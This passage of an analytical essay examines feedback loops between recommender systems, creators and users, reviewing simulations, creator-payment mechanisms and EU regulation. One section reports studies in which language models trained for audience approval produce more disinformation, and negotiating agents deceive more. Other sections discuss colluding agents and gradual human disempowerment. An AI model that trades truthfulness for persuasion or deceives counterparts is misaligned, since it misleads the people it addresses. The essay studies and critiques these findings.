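- Modularity is hard to keep up when the parts adapt to each other. The American constitution separates the branches of government, but over time each has found ways to extend its power.
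- Redundancy makes a system harder to analyse and to change. On X, for instance, if one of the 35 or so sources of strangers' posts stopped supplying angry ones, the others could still supply them.

One objection to the analogy is that drivers and companies adapt for their own reasons, but the artificial neurons in a network don't. Steinhardt concedes part of this, but answers that groups of neurons might come to behave like agents, and that a deployed model interacts with people who do adapt. The objection is much weaker for a recommendation platform, where users and creators are already adaptive agents.

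Steinhardt's examples, which he credits GPT-4 with producing, are a bigger weakness. They are all cases in which an intervention failed or backfired, so they don't show how often interventions work. Talk of emergent goals can make a system sound more purposeful than it is. Negative feedback alone is enough to explain the pandemic example, and anyone who understands the feedback can look for a measure that doesn't depend on how worried people are. YouTube's switch to watch time had an immediate effect, so a platform can respond quickly and in the intended direction even if creators later adapt.

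### Language models that compete for an audience

Two experiments with language models test parts of the thesis. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience and measured how honest they remained. The title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a name for systems that everyone hates but helps sustain.

The researchers had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for the posts were to get as many likes as possible while "staying faithful to the facts", and the instructions for the other two tasks were similar. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each article, the model wrote two posts, the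 audience picked one, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

GPT-4o then checked the results for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table shows the share of texts it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
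|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The most striking figure in the paper's summary is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen, which was trained by a different method.

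Here, a text counts as "disinformation" only if it contains numbers that aren't in the source. The check flagged a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78. It would also flag a true figure from the model's memory, and it would miss a lie without numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 19% and 18% respectively. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Social media disinformation rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method.

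El and Zou also tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56%). So the gain in appeal wasn't limited to simulated customers, at least for sales. They didn't run a similar test for social media posts, and they point out that real users there might know enough to punish a false claim.

The experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction to be truthful less closely when training rewards only popularity. But a badly chosen objective is enough to explain that. Both posts in each training contest came from the same model, so no honest competitor had to match a dishonest one or lose its audience. The race to the bottom that El and Zou warn of would require that pressure.

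Their figures also suggest that a model might lose few votes by being honest in this setting. After training with text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests against the untrained version, a gain of 7.5 points. About 3% more of its posts contained invented numbers. Even if each of those posts won every vote instead of half of them, they would account for only about 1.6 of the 7.5 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better writing or distortions the check couldn't detect. If it was mostly better writing, a model trained for likes with a penalty for false claims would lose little of that gain, as Christiano would expect.

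Later experiments on bargaining and bidding are closer to a real contest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that language models that bargain harder for their own benefit also tend to deceive more, even though the researchers didn't specifically reward deception. But in one-round bidding in *Evolving Deception* (2026), permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive without improving the models' win rates.

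### A social network with simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether the ranking algorithm is to blame. They simulated 500 users with profiles drawn from an American election survey, and GPT-4o-mini made the users' decisions. Over 10,000 steps, users could post about the news, repost and follow each other.

Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follow links connected users of the same party, going by the paper's index of separation. The top 10% of users had between 75% and 80% of all followers. More partisan users also got slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlation with followers was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

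Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic platform had a simple one. Half of each ten-post feed came from accounts the user followed and half from strangers' posts, with heavily reposted ones more likely to appear. The real test of their conclusion is one of their six remedies, which dropped engagement ranking and showed strangers' posts in order of time. They deliberately made all six remedies more extreme than a company would.

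| Remedy | Followers of the most-followed user | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | Much less inequality, but partisan users gained more influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Less inequality, same separation by party |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | Less partisan influence and slightly more links between parties, but attention slightly more concentrated |
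| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting, little change otherwise |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

When the feed showed the newest posts first, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. The ranking therefore caused much of the inequality. Correcting it did not remove the separation by party, so that outcome better supports the thesis that harm can arise when no part is at fault.

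Even so, it isn't clear that the separation was an outcome nobody chose. Larooij and Törnberg argue that reposts make some users more visible, those users gain followers, and the followers see and repost more of the same. But the network would also separate without this loop if each simulated user simply preferred to follow people from their own party. Showing users random profiles and recording whom they chose to follow would help distinguish the two explanations.

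Simulated users may not behave like real people. A language model asked to play a Republican churchgoer may act out a stereotype and follow its own party more faithfully than a real person would. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but they may share the same stereotypes because they learned from similar text. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against data and call their findings a starting point. Their simulation also leaves out whether users enjoy the platform, so it can't show whether people would leave a chronological feed for a rival. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users for a more modest purpose, comparing possible remedies before researchers test them on people.

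### From platforms to societies

Other researchers have extended the argument to populations of AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The report also lists seven risk factors, one of which covers the feedback loops, cycles and chaos described earlier.

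Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning every agent isn't enough to prevent harm. If each creator on a platform had an AI agent that served her perfectly, the agents would still compete for the same places in the feed. They also argue that errors tolerable in one agent may compound in a network, and that a group might acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal these problems.

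The strongest criticism, similar to the replies to Critch, is that people with different interests already have these problems, and capable agents might be better at solving them than people are. Kosoy suggested that agents aligned with their own users could be used to design agents that cooperate. Hammond and colleagues don't show how often the failures would happen. They wrote in 2025 that advanced multi-agent systems were still rare or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses, so they had little direct experience of them. Their list is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging how likely each failure is.

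Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaces most of that work, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens.

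On this account, no AI system has to seize power or disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people in charge to lose to companies that don't, because of the same competitive pressure Critch describes. They also expect people's loss of control in one area to spread to others, as when companies use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. This spread is their answer to the objection that people would notice and act together.

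The link between being needed and being well treated is an obvious weakness. Kulveit and colleagues concede that societies that depended on human labour have still taken away people's rights and committed genocide. Retired people, meanwhile, do little paid work, but governments in democracies rarely ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that working people sustain the institutions that protect pensioners, and nobody has seen what happens to those institutions when few people work.

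*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. If mass unemployment reduced spending, or political turmoil cut off investment, the process might slow itself down. The mutually reinforcing losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to overcome this negative feedback.

Content platforms could provide an early and limited test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A platform that depends on human creators has to keep enough of them satisfied, but in the earlier model of competition with generative AI, a cheap program took most of the traffic. If the argument is right, platforms should offer human creators worse terms as programs supply more of the content, even if every program does just what its owner asked.

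## Ways of steering the whole system

A platform that wants to keep its human creators can send them viewers, change what it pays them or tell them what users want. Users can adjust their own feeds, and regulators can impose obligations on the platform. Researchers have tested most methods for steering creators only in simulations.

### Matching that keeps creators on the platform

*Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) describes a platform with eight users and two creators. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second. A creator who gets fewer than four users in a period leaves for good. An ordinary recommender sends each user to the closer creator, so the second creator gets three users and leaves. From then on, all eight users see the first creator.

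One of the five is almost indifferent between the two creators. If the recommender sends that user to the second creator, each creator has four users and both stay. Suppose that user gets 0.6 from the first creator and 0.55 from the second, everyone else gets 1 from the closer creator, and the second creator's three fans get 0.2 from the first.

| Total benefit to users | Best match now | Forward-looking match |
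|---|---|---|
| First period | 7.60 | 7.55 |
| Each later period | 5.20 | 7.55 |
| Ten periods together | 54.40 | 75.50 |

An A/B test that lasted one period would favour the ordinary recommender, because its cost appears only after the second creator has gone.

Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, turn the idea into a general method. The platform decides which creators to keep and what share π(q, c) of each kind of request q to send to creator c. In the simplest version, it maximises

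total benefit = sum of Q(q)·π(q, c)·r(q, c) over all requests and creators

on the condition that every creator it uses gets a large enough audience:

sum of Q(q)·π(q, c) over all requests ≥ ν(c)

Here Q(q) is the number of requests of kind q, r(q, c) is the benefit of a match, and ν(c) is the smallest audience creator c needs to stay on the platform. The platform may let a creator leave if keeping her would reduce users' benefit too much.

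The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Mladenov and colleagues prove that a fast method can always reach at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible total. In their simulations, they use an even faster method that lets the platform keep fractions of creators, then rounds the answer.

When some topics were much more popular than others, an average of 42 creators survived under this method, compared with 34 under ordinary matching. Users were also better off on average. The method had a similar advantage in larger simulations based on MovieLens ratings and Twitter follower data, although some of the best-served users were worse off. It requires less sacrifice from users when a second good recommendation is worth less to them than the first, because the platform can then use later recommendations to support other creators.

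The total can rise even when one person loses a lot. In another of Mladenov and colleagues' examples, keeping a creator gives nine users a small gain each, while a tenth user loses eight times that amount. The total rises by only one user's gain. The platform can add a penalty for the largest individual loss, but then has to decide how heavy it should be.

Both papers assume that the platform knows how many users each creator needs. If it asked creators for this number, they would have a reason to exaggerate it. Creators who are assured of an audience could also produce less, as they did in the earlier model when matching was precise.

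### Paying creators for what they add

*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewarding better content more can leave users worse off. The paper studies payment rules that are both merit-based and monotone. A rule is merit-based if creators whose work fits a user better earn at least as much from that user as those whose work fits less well, irrelevant work earns nothing, and no creator's pay rises because a rival improved. It is monotone if the total paid to all creators never falls when one of them improves. Paying in proportion to views or engagement usually has both properties.

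In one example, ten creators each choose one topic, and there are 20 users. Eleven users follow the same trend, and the other nine each have a different hobby. The platform pays €1 for a user whom exactly one creator serves. Under a monotone rule, it pays at least €1 in total for that user if several creators serve them. If all ten creators follow the trend, they share at least €11, or €1.10 each. A creator who switched to a hobby would earn €1, so nobody switches. If fewer creators followed the trend, each of them would earn even more, so the others would join them.

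When users look only at the top recommendation, this leaves 11 users satisfied instead of 20. Yao and colleagues prove that if users look at the first K recommendations, large games of this kind reach at most about K/(K + 1) of the best possible welfare, which is 50% for one recommendation and 83% for five. They built the game to make the trend slightly more attractive than any hobby, so the loss on a real platform could be much smaller.

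Their remedy keeps pay merit-based but lets the total fall when a topic gets crowded. Rank the creators by how well they match a user, and call the match of the creator in place i σᵢ. In the simplest version, that creator earns

fᵢ·(σᵢ − σᵢ₊₁) + fᵢ₊₁·(σᵢ₊₁ − σᵢ₊₂) + … + fₙ·σₙ

where the platform sets the numbers f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ fₙ. If users look only at the top recommendation, the platform sets f₁ to 1 and the rest to 0, and the best match earns only its margin over the runner-up. In the example, a lone trend creator earns €11. If a second one joins, neither has a margin and both earn nothing. The other nine creators therefore choose a hobby each, and all 20 users get what they want.

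Yao and colleagues call this a backward rewarding mechanism, because a creator's pay depends on the creators ranked below. The Shapley mediator is a special case. If the platform sets each f to the attention users give that place in the list, any change that raises one creator's profit raises total welfare by the same amount. As creators keep making changes that raise their own profit, welfare therefore rises until no creator can gain by changing alone. The best outcome is always an equilibrium, but some games may also have worse equilibria where creators get stuck.

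In simulations, these rules produced higher welfare than the merit-based monotone rules they were compared with. The formula also has a weakness that doesn't appear in the model, because creators in the model care only about their own pay. A rival who copied the trend creator's videos would earn nothing but would cut her income from €11 to zero, so he could demand money to stop.

### A test with users and creators together

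In their later paper on creators who search by small steps, Yao and colleagues use simpler weights. In the earlier example where two creators got stuck competing for the same user, halving the reward for serving that user was enough to send creators towards the two users nobody served. The general rule is

new weight of a group ∝ old weight × e^(−α × average satisfaction)

The number α sets how fast the weights change. A poorly served group's weight grows over time. The platform can pay creators more for reaching that group, or show the group a wider range of videos so that more creators discover it.

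They tested the second option for three weeks on a large short-video platform. The treatment and control arms each contained 3% of the platform's users and 3% of its creators, and users saw only videos by creators in their own arm. This design avoids much of the interference that affects ordinary A/B tests. Normally, the platform showed each user only the new videos in the top 1% for predicted relevance. In the treatment arm, it relaxed this limit for groups with more weight, and for those with the most weight it excluded only the bottom 10%.

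| Measure | Change in the treatment arm |
|---|---|
| Likes per view | +1.13% |
| Views of new videos | +0.76% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Active popular creators, first week | −0.20% |
| Active popular creators, third week | +0.48% |

Smaller groups of users generally gained more likes per view than the largest ones. Yao and colleagues take the results as a sign that creators made more videos for niche groups. But the published figures don't include what creators made, and users might have given more likes because they saw a better selection of existing videos. The researchers acknowledge that most creators may not have had time to respond in three weeks.

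### Telling creators what users want

A platform can also tell creators about unmet demand. *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023) studies prompts that suggest something to make and promise a minimum audience for it. The Facebook representative who advised a press officer to start a Group gave a similar prompt but, as far as we know, didn't promise an audience.

Creators may need one because they never test topics that they wrongly think are unpopular. Consider a creator who gets 50 viewers for beach videos and thinks snorkelling videos would get 20, when they would really get 80. If her trust in the platform is λ, on a scale from 0 to 1, a promise of 80 viewers changes her estimate to

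(1 − λ) × 20 + λ × 80

With λ = 0.4 the estimate is 44 and she keeps making beach videos, but with λ = 0.6 it is 56 and she tries snorkelling. Prasad and colleagues therefore have the platform build trust first, by promising her the audience she already gets and then delivering it.

If a creator doubts that she can make a diving video, the platform can suggest snorkelling first, then diving once that succeeds. Coordinating several creators is harder. If two creators would each do better work on the other's topic, they have to swap at the same time, or one topic will go uncovered for a while.

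In simulations with five creators and 20 possible topics, prompts left users 9% better off at the end than the best policy without prompts. On MovieLens data, the gain was 3–4%. Re-matching users as creators moved had a larger effect, even without prompts. It improved on a fixed match by 18% to 62% on average. The exact method for planning prompts can't yet handle a real platform. With 50 topics, ten creators and 100 users, the software had found no workable plan after 12 hours.

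Prompts can also lead to oversupply. If the platform tells a hundred creators about the same gap, they may make several times more content than is needed to fill it, and those who don't get the audience they were promised will trust the next prompt less.

### Fairness over time

De Pasquale and colleagues approach the same problem through fairness. In one example, three creators serve 210 users split into three groups. The table shows how much each user values each creator's work.

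| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 100 users | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group B, 100 users | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group C, 10 users | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A creator's chance of staying depends on her share of all recommendations. The chance is about 12% at a share of 8%, 50% at 10% and 99% at 15%. If the recommender shows every user their favourite creator, Creator 2 gets 10 of the 210 recommendations, or 4.8%, and almost certainly leaves. Group C must then settle for Creator 1.

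A rule that guaranteed every creator 8% in every round wouldn't solve this. The platform could follow the rule and still probably lose Creator 2. Her departure wouldn't violate it, because the rule protects only creators who are still there.

At 15% she stays, but guaranteeing every creator a minimum also forces the platform to recommend Creator 3, whose work hardly anyone wants. De Pasquale and colleagues instead propose setting each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users value her work. The totals below are rough calculations from their numbers.

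| Rule | Creator 2 | Benefit to each user in Group C | Total for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best match | Leaves | 0.2 | 182 |
| At least 15% for every creator | Stays | 0.9 | 150 |
| Minimum in proportion to demand | Stays | 0.9 | 178 |

The last rule is much better than a flat guarantee, but the total is still slightly lower than if Creator 2 had left. In this example, the reason to keep her is fairness to Group C. The case for keeping her would be stronger if creators with enough support improved over time, which De Pasquale and colleagues suggest can happen. They also point out that Creator 3 might be worth keeping if nobody else expressed her point of view.

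The platform doesn't have to meet its target in every round. A news site might have many sports readers at weekends and few on Tuesdays. If it owes sports writers a certain amount of exposure per week, it can provide most of it on Saturday, when people want to read them. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple controller for this:

adjusted score = original score + γ × shortfall

The shortfall is how far a group of creators has fallen behind a steady schedule, and γ sets the strength of the correction. For example, with a target of 700 views a week, sports writers should have 400 after four days. If they have 250, the shortfall is 150, and γ = 0.001 adds 0.15 to their scores.

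This controller would still push sports articles on a Thursday, even though Saturday's readers would have made up the shortfall. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest replacing the steady schedule with a forecast of demand. The controller also can't determine whether 700 views are enough to keep the writers, because that depends on how the writers respond. De Pasquale and colleagues conclude that no fairness rule helps in every system.

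### Topic controls for users

In December 2025, Instagram introduced a control called "Your Algorithm" for its short videos, first in the United States. It shows users the topics Instagram has inferred they like and lets them add or remove some. Threads, which Meta also owns, followed in February 2026 with "Dear Algo". Users write a public post that starts with those words and describes what they want to see more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days.

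These controls give a platform information that its logs lack. With a topic list, Alice could just say that she still likes romances.

Independent tests of either control are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from older buttons on YouTube. A 2022 study of more than 20,000 volunteers by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. In 2024, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick tested the buttons with automated accounts. "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted topic from the accounts' homepages, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. In their survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed.

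People's behavior may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues' bots pressed the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as usual. A person who asks for fewer angry posts but keeps replying to them gives the recommender conflicting signals, and the replies continue after a three-day request expires. Creators can also respond, for instance by adding popular topics to largely unrelated videos.

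### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires most platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone likes. They must assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or mental health, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must consider the recommender's design, and the platforms must reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check compliance, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

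Researchers can ask for public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to apply for internal data to study systemic risks. That could help them study the whole feedback loop, including how creators respond. But data access doesn't let them choose the ranking, so they would still depend on the company for experiments.

Enforcement began with matters that are easier to check than feedback. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid blue checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of its recommender, including the switch to a system based on Grok. In February, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as endless scrolling and its highly personalised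 recommender. TikTok can contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

National courts can also apply the Act. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a feed that doesn't use profiling and stays on once they choose it. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that such a feed won't necessarily reverse earlier effects, since people may keep following accounts they found through the algorithm.

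The law allows a risk assessment to cover harm that arises from the interaction between recommenders, creators and users, since it covers risks from how people use a service as well as from its design. Measuring such harm is harder, because an ordinary A/B test can miss the creators' response, as in the earlier example of angry posts. If it does, an assessment based on the test will also be wrong, even if the company reports the result honestly.

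Each company also assesses only its own service. If two platforms favor posts that provoke anger because each would lose users if it stopped alone, neither assessment covers the competition between them. A yearly report may be out of date, since a platform can change its ranking at any time, as X did in July 2026.

### When an intervention changes the response

All these methods rely on assumptions about how people will respond, and most of the evidence for those assumptions comes from before the intervention. A platform might use the audiences of creators who left in the past to estimate how many viewers a creator needs to stay. But once creators learn that the platform sends viewers to anyone close to leaving, some who plan to stay will threaten to leave. The old estimate then no longer applies to them. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that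 patterns found under one policy may not hold under another.

A platform can rely less on forecasts by making small changes and watching what happens. Yao and colleagues' weights work this way, since they are calculated from users' measured satisfaction, without a theory of how creators behave. The platform has to choose how often to update the weights. With α = 0.5, a group whose satisfaction is 0.6 below everyone else's gains about 35% in weight relative to the others at each update. If the platform updates daily, the group's relative weight is about six times as high after six days, before most creators have had time to make a video for it. By the time the videos arrive, the reward may have attracted far too many creators.

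The platform could prevent this by waiting for creators to respond before each update. But if creators take two months to respond, the platform can make only six updates a year, and users' tastes may change between updates.
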